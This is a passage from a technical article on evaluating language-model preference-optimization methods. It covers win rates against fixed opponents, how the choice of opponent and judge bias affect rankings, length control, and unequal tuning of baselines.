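| SelectiveDPO | 3.91% | 44 | 3.12% | 45 |
| MixDPO | 7.67% | 54 | 3.45% | 45 |

On Mistral, MixDPO's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo is 49% higher than DPO's, but the difference is only 2.5 points. In raw wins, MixDPO leads by 16 prompts, or about 1.7 standard errors if the two scores are independent. The improvement may still be large, because GPT-4 Turbo is too strong an opponent to measure it well. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the same difference in log-odds would produce a gap of about 10 points against an opponent as strong as the DPO model.

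On Qwen, MixDPO and SelectiveDPO each won 45 prompts, so MixDPO's lead comes entirely from the length adjustment. Converting these scores to log-odds doesn't solve the problem, because the SFT model's score is based on eight wins. Four more wins would have raised its log-odds by 0.4, more than the improvement in the invented example.

MixDPO's advantage over DPO also depended on the benchmark. With Llama 3 8B, its win rate was higher than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2.0 (14.4% to 9.4%) but lower on Arena-Hard (16.6% to 20.4%), where the opponent was the older GPT-4-0314. The benchmarks' prompts differ too, so the opponent may not be the reason.

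*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures win rates against text-davinci-003, a 2022 model that AlpacaEval had dropped as an opponent because it was too easy to beat. The paper's method, DMAPO, trains on a small set of answers that several AI evaluators all rate as good or all rate as bad. The starting model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, already won 96.0% of the time. Six existing preference methods scored between 95.5% and 96.3%, and DMAPO scored 98.0%.

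A weak opponent can also make a large decline in quality look small. Further SFT lowered the starting model's win rate from 96.0% to 86.1%, which still looks like a strong result. That is a drop of 1.35 in log-odds, and the same drop would take the win rate from 50% to about 21% against an opponent as strong as the starting model.

Yao and colleagues consider the length-controlled win rates more informative because the raw ones are all so high. But length control doesn't make the opponent stronger, and the six existing methods' length-controlled win rates are still close together, at 91.5% to 93.5%.

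Comparing the models directly gave a much clearer result with fewer prompts. DMAPO was compared with ORPO, the best of the six by raw win rate, on 129 prompts held out of training. GPT-4o chose DMAPO's answer 54.3% of the time and ORPO's 27.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. Counting ties as half gives DMAPO a win rate of 63.6%, about 3.6 standard errors above 50%. Against text-davinci-003, DMAPO's lead over ORPO was 1.7 points, or about two standard errors for a single run on 805 prompts.

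The two results are consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rates against text-davinci-003 imply that DMAPO would beat ORPO 65% of the time, close to the 63.6% observed on different prompts. The large difference between the two methods looked small against text-davinci-003 because it is a weak opponent.

### The same models against two opponents

Papers like these differ in their models, judges and prompts as well as their opponents. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it tests the same models against both GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-0613, with the same prompts and judge. The paper studies direct Nash optimization (DNO), which trains a model in rounds. In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt, GPT-4o rates them alongside its own answer, and the model trains on pairs with clearly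 different ratings.

The results for Mistral 7B Instruct follow the pattern in the invented example. These are length-controlled win rates, with the relative gains and log-odds calculated from them:

| | Against GPT-4o | Against GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.8% | 18.4% |
| After three rounds of DNO | 18.4% | 38.2% |
| Gain in points | 11.7 | 19.8 |
| Relative gain | 172% | 108% |
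| Gain in log-odds | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| After SFT instead of DNO | 5.4% | 14.8% |
| Loss in points | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Loss in log-odds | 0.25 | 0.26 |

DNO's gain is smaller in points but larger in relative terms against the stronger opponent. An author could make the gain look larger by reporting either the 19.8-point gain against the weaker opponent or the 172% relative gain against the stronger one. In log-odds, the benefit of DNO and the harm from SFT are each nearly the same against both opponents.

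The Bradley–Terry model can't explain every difference between the two opponents. Mistral's third round of DNO raised its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 13.6% to 18.4%, but its win rate against GPT-4-0613 fell from 38.7% to 38.2%. Tsai and colleagues suggest that training on GPT-4o's answers may have made the model imitate GPT-4o, and that the judge may treat such answers differently when GPT-4o is also the opponent. They trained each model only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

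With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the choice of opponent changed which method scored higher. After one round, DNO's length-adjusted win rate was 39.0% to ordinary DPO's 37.0% against GPT-4o, but 61.4% to DPO's 66.4% against GPT-4-0613. DNO had the higher raw win rate against both opponents, so the reversal depends on the length adjustment. Against GPT-4-0613, that adjustment raised the DPO model's score by 12 points and lowered the starting model's by 13, although their answers had nearly the same average length. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about the methods. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that rankings can also depend on the opponent when judges have circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

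Tsai and colleagues warn readers not to compare their win rates with the public leaderboard or with other papers, because they used different opponents, a different judge and different settings for generating answers. The original DNO study reported a raw win rate of 25.0% against GPT-4 Turbo after three rounds. Tsai and colleagues' version of DNO, a Mistral model, scored 18.5% against GPT-4o and 37.9% against GPT-4-0613. Depending on the opponent, their version could seem worse than the original or much better. Neither conclusion would be justified, because the original study also began with a different model.

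### When direct and indirect comparisons disagree

Win rates from human judges have the same problem. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, wrote training data to align a small Arabic–English model with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. They trained three versions of the model, each with SFT and DPO. The standard version used only general data. A second version added about 2,800 expert-approved answers to the SFT stage, and the full version also added about 5,400 preference pairs to the DPO stage.

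Three experts then compared the versions on 150 prompts without knowing which was which:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Both answers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New SFT data against standard | 51.3% | 14.4% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| New SFT and preference data against standard | 45.8% | 12.7% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| New SFT and preference data against new SFT data only | 28.0% | 20.9% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

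Adding the new preference data lowered the model's win rate against the standard version by 5.5 points. But when compared directly with the model without that data, the model with it won more often than it lost.

Neither difference is reliable. The direct result has a p-value of 0.17, and the 5.5-point gap is less than two standard errors. The gap also depends on how undecided verdicts are counted. If ties and double failures each count as half a win, the scores against the standard version are 68.4% without the preference data and 66.6% with it. The gap disappears if only decided comparisons count, with scores of 78.1% and 78.3%.

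Sencar and colleagues rely on the direct comparison to rank the two versions, and they call its result inconclusive. That seems right, especially since the experts in this comparison agreed on individual prompts barely more often than they would by chance. A reader who saw only the wins against the standard version might have concluded that the preference data did harm.

### Testing 22 models as opponents

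In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of opponent affects a whole ranking. They used 22 models that had both answers to Arena-Hard 2.0's 750 prompts and a human rating on Chatbot Arena. Five open AI judges each compared all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, making 173,250 judgments per judge and 866,250 in total.

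For each judge, they fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to the full tournament and treated the resulting ranking as the standard. They then ranked the models using only the comparisons against one opponent, and repeated this for all 22 opponents. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

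The table shows some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The last column gives the share of informative comparisons, meaning prompts on which two candidates get different verdicts against the same opponent:

| Opponent | Agreement with the tournament | Agreement with human ranking | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3-mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
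| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 0.571 | 57.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

The ranking put five of the 231 pairs in the wrong order when the opponent was Gemma 3 27B, and 21 when it was o3, the strongest model in the group. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues plotted agreement with the tournament against each opponent's rank, the points formed an upside-down U, with mid-ranked models making the best opponents.

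The evidence against using very strong opponents is firmer than the evidence against using very weak ones. All five judges produced their least accurate ranking when o3 was the opponent, measured against either the tournament or the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick was a poor opponent when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, but better than average when either GPT-OSS model was. The judges also ranked the models differently, so a model near the bottom for one judge could be nearer the middle for another.

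In a smaller test with 11 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, the two worst opponents were at opposite ends of the strength range. Falcon 40B, a weak model from 2023, had the lowest agreement, at 0.600. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the kind of opponent AlpacaEval 2.0 uses by default, had the second lowest, at 0.782. Arena-Hard 2.0's opponent for hard prompts, o3-mini, was a better choice for its time because it had the most informative comparisons of the 22. The best opponent is near the middle of the group under test, so o3-mini would be a worse choice for a group of much stronger models.

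### Why extreme opponents waste comparisons

The o3 model beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. The judges distinguished narrow losses from clear ones, so when one candidate lost narrowly to o3 and another lost clearly, the prompt still gives some evidence about which is better. This is how 45% of comparisons against o3 could be informative even though it swept two-thirds of the prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe the sweep as wasting two-thirds of the evaluation budget, which would be true if the judges recorded only wins and losses.

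If the judge records only wins and losses, two candidates with win rates p and q get different verdicts with probability

informative share = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If the verdicts on two equally good candidates are independent, they differ most often when each candidate beats the opponent half the time. Even then, they differ on only 50% of prompts. The 61% for o3-mini was possible because it was based on verdicts finer than a simple win or loss.

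In the invented example with the DPO model and the new model, the choice of opponent changes how many prompts are informative. The new model does better than the DPO model on 57.4% of the informative prompts against any opponent, because its odds of winning are always 35% higher. That is also its chance of beating the DPO model in a direct comparison. A very strong or very weak opponent is therefore a poor choice mainly because few prompts are informative.

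Opponents with more informative comparisons usually gave rankings closer to the tournament's, with a correlation of about 0.77 across the 22 opponents. More prompts help, but not equally for every opponent. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average fixed opponent needed around 600 prompts to match human rankings about as well as the full tournament did, while agreement with o3 as the opponent stayed well below that level even with all 750.

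### How many prompts a comparison needs

A sign test can turn the number of informative comparisons into a required test size. It ignores prompts on which both candidates get the same verdict, counts how often each candidate gets the better verdict on the rest, and checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance. If the better candidate is ahead on a share s of the informative prompts, the number of informative prompts needed is approximately

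n = ((0.822 + 0.842 × √(s(1 − s))) / (s − 0.5))²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Dividing n by the informative share gives the total number of prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated these sizes for their best and worst opponents:

| Better candidate's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3-mini as opponent | Total with o3 as opponent |
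|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard 2.0's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60% share but not a 55% share, even with o3-mini as the opponent. Detecting a 55% share requires 617 informative prompts with a one-sided test, or about 780 with a two-sided test, which doesn't assume in advance which candidate is better.

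The same formula shows what an extreme opponent costs in the invented example. The new model's 57.4% share requires about 277 informative prompts, and the total depends on the opponent:

| Opponent's strength compared with the DPO model | Informative share | Total prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units weaker | 3% | about 9,000 |
| 2 units weaker | 19% | about 1,500 |
| Equal | 50% | about 550 |
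| 2 units stronger | 24% | about 1,200 |
| 4 units stronger | 4% | about 6,700 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for how far apart the two verdicts are. In simulations based on their own judgments, it needed 930 prompts to detect a small difference, compared with 1,143 for the sign test at the same average informative share of 54%. Even 930 prompts is more than Arena-Hard 2.0 has.

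These totals are probably too low for many studies of preference methods. The informative shares are averages over all pairs of models, including pairs of very different quality. Two models that start from the same SFT model often write similar answers, so the judge is likely to give them the same verdict more often. If only 30% of comparisons were informative, detecting a 55% share would take about 2,060 prompts. The study describes its totals as approximate because they rely on an average.

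### Weak agreement with human rankings

The tournament is a convenient standard, but the judge's mistakes affect its ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the full tournament's agreement with the human ranking was only 0.495, meaning it put about three-quarters of pairs in the same order as human voters. Using a single opponent gave agreement from 0.324 to 0.581, depending on the opponent. The prompts may explain part of the disagreement, since Arena-Hard 2.0 consists mostly of hard coding and mathematics problems, while Chatbot Arena's voters ask about anything they like.

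The opponents that best matched the tournament were often not the ones that best matched human voters. Qwen3 235B ranked third from last for agreement with the tournament but second for agreement with human voters. The correlation between the two measures, calculated from the published results for DeepSeek-V3, is 0.34 across all 22 opponents and 0.08 without o3. These results are good evidence that o3 was a bad opponent for this group, but little evidence that choosing among the other 21 by their agreement with the tournament would bring a ranking closer to human preferences.

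Don-Yehiya and colleagues also conclude that the choice of opponent matters about as much as the choice of judge, or more. Changing the opponent moved agreement with the human ranking by 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge, while changing the judge moved the full tournament's agreement by 0.18. But they compared 22 opponents and only five judges, and a larger set usually has a wider range. Standard deviations are a fairer comparison. They were 0.04 to 0.07 across opponents and about 0.07 across judges, so by that measure the two choices matter about equally.

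These results come from one group of 22 models, with a smaller check on 11. There is good reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere because of how win rates are calculated, but the size of the effect will depend on how far apart the models are.

### Comparing the candidates directly

Researchers who propose a new preference method usually need to know whether it beats one existing method, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing the two directly. In the invented example, a direct comparison would need about 277 judgments. Using an outside opponent of equal strength would need about four times as many, because it would take about 550 prompts with two judgments each. With three candidates, comparing every pair takes three judgments per prompt, the same number as comparing each candidate with an outside opponent.

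A fixed opponent is useful for ranking many models, because comparing every pair would take far more judgments. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest choosing the opponent by using existing leaderboards to rule out the strongest and weakest models, then checking the rest on a small sample. In their tests, estimates of the 22 opponents' informative shares based on ten prompts and eight candidates had a correlation above 0.91 with the full results. They also ask researchers to publish the informative share along with the ranking.

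*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) also describes a way to rank many models without a fixed opponent or a full tournament. A sorting algorithm decides which models to compare. For each pair, a language model predicts which prompts are likely to produce a clear preference, and the system chooses those prompts more often. It then gives them less weight in the running total of evidence, so that the choice of prompts doesn't bias the result.

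The comparison stops once the evidence for one model is strong enough. If the researchers accept a 5% chance of picking the wrong model, the evidence score must reach 20. A bad prediction about the prompts makes the comparison slower but doesn't raise this error rate. In experiments on simulated and real data, the method produced accurate rankings with about 7–22% of the full number of judgments. It saves judgments by stopping as soon as the better model is identified, so it isn't designed to estimate precisely how much better that model is.

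## Whether AI judges can separate models of similar quality

Comparing two candidates directly removes the outside opponent, but the result still depends on the judge. Random judging errors shrink the measured difference between the candidates, and a bias toward one candidate's style can create a difference where people would see none. Using more prompts makes a shrunken difference easier to detect but doesn't remove the style bias.

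### How random errors compress a win rate

Suppose people would prefer a candidate's answer on 95 of every 100 prompts, and the judge picks the wrong answer 10% of the time. The judge credits the candidate with 90% of its 95 real wins, or 85.5, and with 10% of its five real losses, or 0.5. The measured win rate is 86%. With an error rate of e in both directions,

measured win rate = e + (1 − 2e) × true win rate

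If an AI judge picks the wrong answer in 10% of comparisons, whichever model is better, a model that people always prefer will be expected to score 90%, and no model can be expected to score higher. A rise in the true win rate from 95% to 97% will then appear as a rise of only 1.6 points. Wrong labels affect a reward model's score in the same way.

Real judges probably make more errors than this. If GPT-4's 31% disagreement with the human majority on AlpacaEval were all random error, a true gain of 5 points would appear as 1.9 points. Near a win rate of 50%, researchers would need almost seven times as many prompts to detect the gain as with a perfect judge. The human majority can also be wrong, so this estimate is somewhat pessimistic.

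The two kinds of error can also have different rates. Let h be the chance that the judge picks the candidate when people prefer it, and f the chance that the judge picks the candidate when people prefer the opponent. The formula then becomes

measured win rate = f + (h − f) × true win rate

Suppose an AI judge picks a model's answer 90% of the time when people prefer it and 30% of the time when they don't. A true win rate of 50% then looks like 60%, and a true 95% looks like 87%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend estimating these two rates from a sample of prompts that people have also judged, then using them to calculate the true win rate. When they tested this on six models in Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the average error fell for all six. But the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide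 to detect a gain of a few points.

It is often better to use the human judgments alone. If the judge is equally accurate whichever model's answer people prefer, Lee and colleagues' formulas imply that it must agree with people on about 85% of prompts before the corrected win rate is more precise than the human sample's. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena's prompts, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval's. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that another family of corrections is more precise than this one. The best of these adjust the human sample's win rate using the AI verdicts, and give the verdicts less weight if the judge is poor.

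### Ties that come from the judge

Ties also pull win rates toward 50%. If a judge declares a tie on a random 20% of prompts and is right on the rest, a true win rate of 95% again appears as 86% when each tie counts as half a win.

Showing each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results can also produce ties, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives each candidate one win. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found many such cases with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. After averaging, its verdicts clustered around 50%, even for models of clearly different quality.

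How ties are counted matters most when the models being compared are nearly identical. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with three compressed versions of itself and two smaller models. Language models choose each word partly at random, so even two identical models can give different answers. The researchers ran the models once with separate random numbers and once with shared ones, which make similar models more likely to choose the same words. GPT-4o judged the answers and could declare ties.

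With shared rather than separate random numbers, the 8-bit compressed version tied with the original 24% more often. Its average win rate against the other five models fell from 38.3% to 35.6%, although the model had not changed. The original ranked first alone instead of sharing first place with the compressed version.

These win rates gave no credit for ties. Suppose one model gives the good answer to a prompt 60% of the time and another 50%, and that two answers of the same quality tie. The better model wins 30% of the time and loses 20% if the models use separate random numbers, but wins 10% and never loses if they share them. The usual convention of counting a tie as half a win gives 55% in both cases, so it removes the problem in this simple setting.

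### Errors that favor one candidate

Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can create a false gain. Suppose two candidates are equally good, and people prefer each to the same opponent on half the prompts. The judge mislabels 10% of the first candidate's wins and 10% of its losses, so it scores 50%. The judge favors the second candidate's style, so it recognizes 95% of that candidate's real wins but also counts 20% of its real losses as wins, for a score of 57.5%. Testing on more prompts would make this 7.5-point gain look more certain without removing the bias that caused it.

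*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that an AI judge can rank two models in the wrong order. AI judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large, one of the judges, scored it 12.7 points lower. Mistral Large marked Qwen's right answers as correct more often than its wrong ones, by 38 percentage points. For Gemma the gap was only 9 points, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

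Correcting both models with the same error rates made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. The most reliable correction in the study, which used separate human labels for each model, restored the right order but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. The judges in this experiment graded one answer at a time, but Fiedler notes that the same formula applies to win rates.

### What length control removes

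The best-known systematic error is a preference for long answers. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer AlpacaEval's prompts in as much detail as possible and compared these with its ordinary answers. The longer answers won 64.3% of the time. When they asked for concise answers instead, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

To adjust for length, they fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + prompt term

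The model term measures how good the candidate is compared with the opponent, and the prompt term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so each additional paragraph matters less than the one before.

After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero, convert the remaining log-odds into a win rate for each prompt, and average the results. Suppose the model and prompt terms add up to 0.4, φ is 0.8, and the candidate's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then 0.61, and removing it lowers the predicted chance of a win from 73% to 60%.

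Length control narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But some effect of verbosity remained. Claude 2.1 still scored 30.3% when asked for detail and 18.2% when asked to be concise.

A developer could also game the formula by cutting all the weak answers down to a few characters, so that the regression would attribute their losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, compared with a raw win rate of 3.7%. They now penalize large values of φ, which lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

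The regression can separate length from quality only if the length difference varies from prompt to prompt. If a preference method makes every answer longer by about the same amount, the penalty causes the regression to credit much of the benefit of the extra length to the model term, so the length-controlled win rate still includes it.

Length control can also remove real quality, because some users want the extra information in a longer answer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into a part that does not depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much information the answer contains. Length control leaves other biases in place, including a judge's preference for lists or for its own answers, though Dubois and colleagues point out that researchers could add terms for these to the regression.

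### Agreement with human votes when scores are close

Developers of automatic benchmarks usually defend them by showing that they rank models much as human voters do. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the wrong test for research on preference methods. The models in these rankings often differ widely in quality, whereas a paper on a new method usually compares versions of the same model. Xu, Gaur and colleagues also write that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimization report only AlpacaEval results, but they don't explain how they got this figure.

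For each benchmark, they measured agreement with Chatbot Arena's ranking using Kendall's tau, first over all pairs of models and then only over pairs with similar benchmark scores. They took 2 points as the typical gain in recent papers:

| Benchmark | All pairs | Under 2 points apart | Under 5 points | Under 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
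| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| WildBench | 0.82 | too few pairs | too few pairs | 0.44 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

WildBench uses difficult requests from real users, and MixEval combines questions from existing benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a typical gain is only about 0.5 points. Agreement there is 0.79 over all pairs but falls to 0.35 for pairs whose scores differ by about that much.

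If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.87 means length-controlled AlpacaEval puts about 93% of all pairs in the same order as human voters. A tau of 0.20 means it does so for about 60% of the close pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Xu and colleagues conclude that gains this small are not meaningful.

### How much of the drop is ordinary noise

Agreement would fall for close pairs even if the judge had no systematic errors, for much the same reason that restricting the range of a variable weakens its correlation with another. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the difference between two win rates near 20% has a standard error of about 2 points if the scores are independent, so many pairs less than 2 points apart will be ranked in the wrong order by chance.

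If the human ranking were perfect, the judge were unbiased, and small true differences of every size were equally common, we would expect agreement of 0.37 for pairs under 2 points apart, 0.68 for those under 5, and 0.84 for those under 10. The agreement from AlpacaEval 2.0's raw scores is only 0.05 to 0.08 below these figures, while the agreement from its length-controlled scores is 0.11 to 0.17 below.

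Much of the drop is therefore expected from a benchmark of this size. The true standard error is probably smaller than 2 points because all the models answer the same prompts, and if so, judge errors would explain more of the drop. The figures for close pairs are also imprecise. MixEval-Hard has an agreement of −1 for pairs less than 0.3 points apart, which means it ranked every pair in the wrong order, most likely because there were very few such pairs.

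Noise in the human ranking also lowers agreement. Gao and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals in Chatbot Arena did not overlap. Agreement still fell sharply as the models got closer, so noise in the human ranking does not fully explain the drop. When GPT-4o judged answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, agreement was 25 points lower (on a scale where perfect agreement is 100) for models about 40 rating points apart. With that gap, people prefer the better model about 56% of the time.

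A 2-point lead on AlpacaEval is thus weak evidence. It is hard to judge from these studies how strong that evidence is for preference methods, since most of the model pairs came from different developers. Two models trained from the same SFT model often write in a similar style, so some of the judge's biases may cancel out. But if one method makes answers longer or adds more lists, the judge's bias toward those features will appear as a gain.

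### Changing the opponent does not rescue close comparisons

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a better opponent would help. They first ranked the models by their win rates against a single opponent, using 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. They did this with ten opponents in turn, and agreement with the site's official ranking was only 0.40 to 0.58.

Some of this disagreement is sampling noise, because each opponent had only about 50 to 120 votes per rival model. But agreement was lowest when the opponent was GPT-4 Turbo, the usual one in AlpacaEval 2.0, even though it had the most votes of the ten. GPT-4 Turbo was the best opponent for ranking the top quarter of models but a poor one for ranking the rest, which fits the inverted U found in later work.

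A follow-up test reran AlpacaEval with 20 different opponents and 46 candidates. The opponents' strength made little difference for pairs under 2 points apart. Average agreement for these pairs was between −0.01 and 0.14, whichever quarter of the human ranking the opponents came from.

Using several opponents seemed to work better on WildBench, which averages the results against three. Agreement for pairs under 2 points apart was 0.46 with all three and zero or negative with each one alone. However, only 11 pairs in the published scores were this close, and the combined score ordered eight of them correctly. Guessing would get at least eight right about 11% of the time. WildBench's method also needs three times as many judgments as using one opponent. When the team divided AlpacaEval's usual number of judgments among several opponents, agreement for close pairs stayed below 0.1.

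### Circular preferences

A judge's overall preferences can be circular even if its verdicts on each prompt are perfectly consistent. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of coding, writing and advice prompts, and the judge ranks three models like this:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
| Advice | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B on coding and advice, B beats model C on coding and writing, and C beats A on writing and advice. The winner of each pairing wins 67% of the time. If C is the fixed opponent, B scores 67% and A scores 33%, so B looks much better than A even though A beats B in a direct comparison.

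The Bradley–Terry model can't describe these results because no three strength scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Its best fit gives all three models equal strength and predicts 50% for every match.

Judges can also contradict themselves on a single prompt, for example by preferring A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for detail. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval's prompts. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the verdicts. They treated averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties. The table shows how often the verdicts on three models were inconsistent, with and without this rule for ties:

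| Judge and models | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, three clearly different models | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three similar models | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, three clearly different models | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, three similar models | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The higher figures include cases that are hardly contradictions. If A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, two small differences may have added up to a noticeable one. True circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are much rarer. Even for similar models, GPT-4 Turbo produced them on only 2.9% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected if it chose at random.

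Asking GPT-4 Turbo to explain its reasoning first made its verdicts depend less on the order of the answers, but it also raised the number of prompts with circular verdicts among the similar models from 23 to 47 out of 805. Letting it declare ties as well raised the number of inconsistent cases to 92. But when near-even verdicts were counted as ties both with and without the tie option, allowing ties lowered the number slightly, from 153 to 144, so the evidence that allowing ties makes verdicts less consistent is mixed.

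### Whether one strength scale is enough

Circles almost disappear when researchers average over many prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the study found none in the overall win rates of 20 models. When the researchers kept only one verdict per comparison, with the two answers in random order, a circle appeared in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude beat Qwen. This suggests that noise and position bias cause many of the circles between whole models.

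Smaller departures from a single scale remained. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, which won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would also beat Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%. This difference is about 1.5 standard errors if the three win rates are independent, so it could be due to chance.

Although these departures were small, rankings often changed with the choice of opponent. When each of the 20 models served in turn as the opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. On average across pairs of these rankings, 61% of models held the same position. Comparing exact positions is a strict measure, since one swap between neighbors changes two of them. Sampling noise or an opponent of extreme strength can also cause swaps even without circular preferences.

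A full tournament raised agreement with Chatbot Arena from 0.821 to 0.863 after length control. With 20 models, that means about four more of the 190 model pairs were ranked in the same order as in Chatbot Arena.

A single strength scale is therefore a good approximation for ranking models of very different quality. It is less reliable for judging the small gains reported in papers on preference methods. The 4-point departure from the scale in the GPT-4 Turbo example is twice the typical gain of 2 points. If departures like this are real, a method that leads by 2 points against an outside opponent could still lose a direct comparison.

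## Gains over methods that were tuned less carefully

Even with a perfect judge, a comparison is unfair if the researchers tuned one model more carefully than the other. A team that proposes a new method usually trains the comparison method too, and it has more reason to spend time tuning its own method. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, describe a common practice in which researchers try many settings for the new method, keep the best result, and compare it with an existing method at fixed default settings.

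Cost is one reason. Ahrabian and colleagues spent about 86,000 GPU-hours on a thorough search for three methods on a single language model.

### How a comparison method ends up weaker

The comparison method may start from a worse model than the method being tested. ORPO, for example, combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and got a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 23.4% for DPO, which started from an SFT model. When they gave ORPO a separate SFT stage as well and removed the SFT term from its loss, its score rose to 24.1%, so DPO's 8.6-point lead had come from the order of the training stages and not from its loss.

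The new method may also get more tuning attempts than the baseline. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three values of β and three learning rates for DPO, which makes nine combinations. The paper's new variant, N-DPO, has an extra parameter with five values, so it got 45 attempts if the researchers tried every combination.

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, list three values of β for DPO and 24 combinations of settings for SimPO, the method they build on. They write that they tuned every comparison method extensively. But on Mistral 7B, their scores for DPO, SimPO and four other methods match those in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) to the last digit. These scores most likely come from the earlier paper. Reusing published scores saves money, but the old and new runs may then differ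 in software and in how thoroughly each team searched for good settings.

Finally, a search can miss the best values because its range excludes them. Liao and colleagues list 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as the values of β for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best chat results for DPO with lower values, 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) uses recommended values without a search, including the original default of 0.1 for DPO on small and medium datasets. That is about 30 times the value that worked best for Llama 3.1 8B, though it may suit a different model or dataset better.

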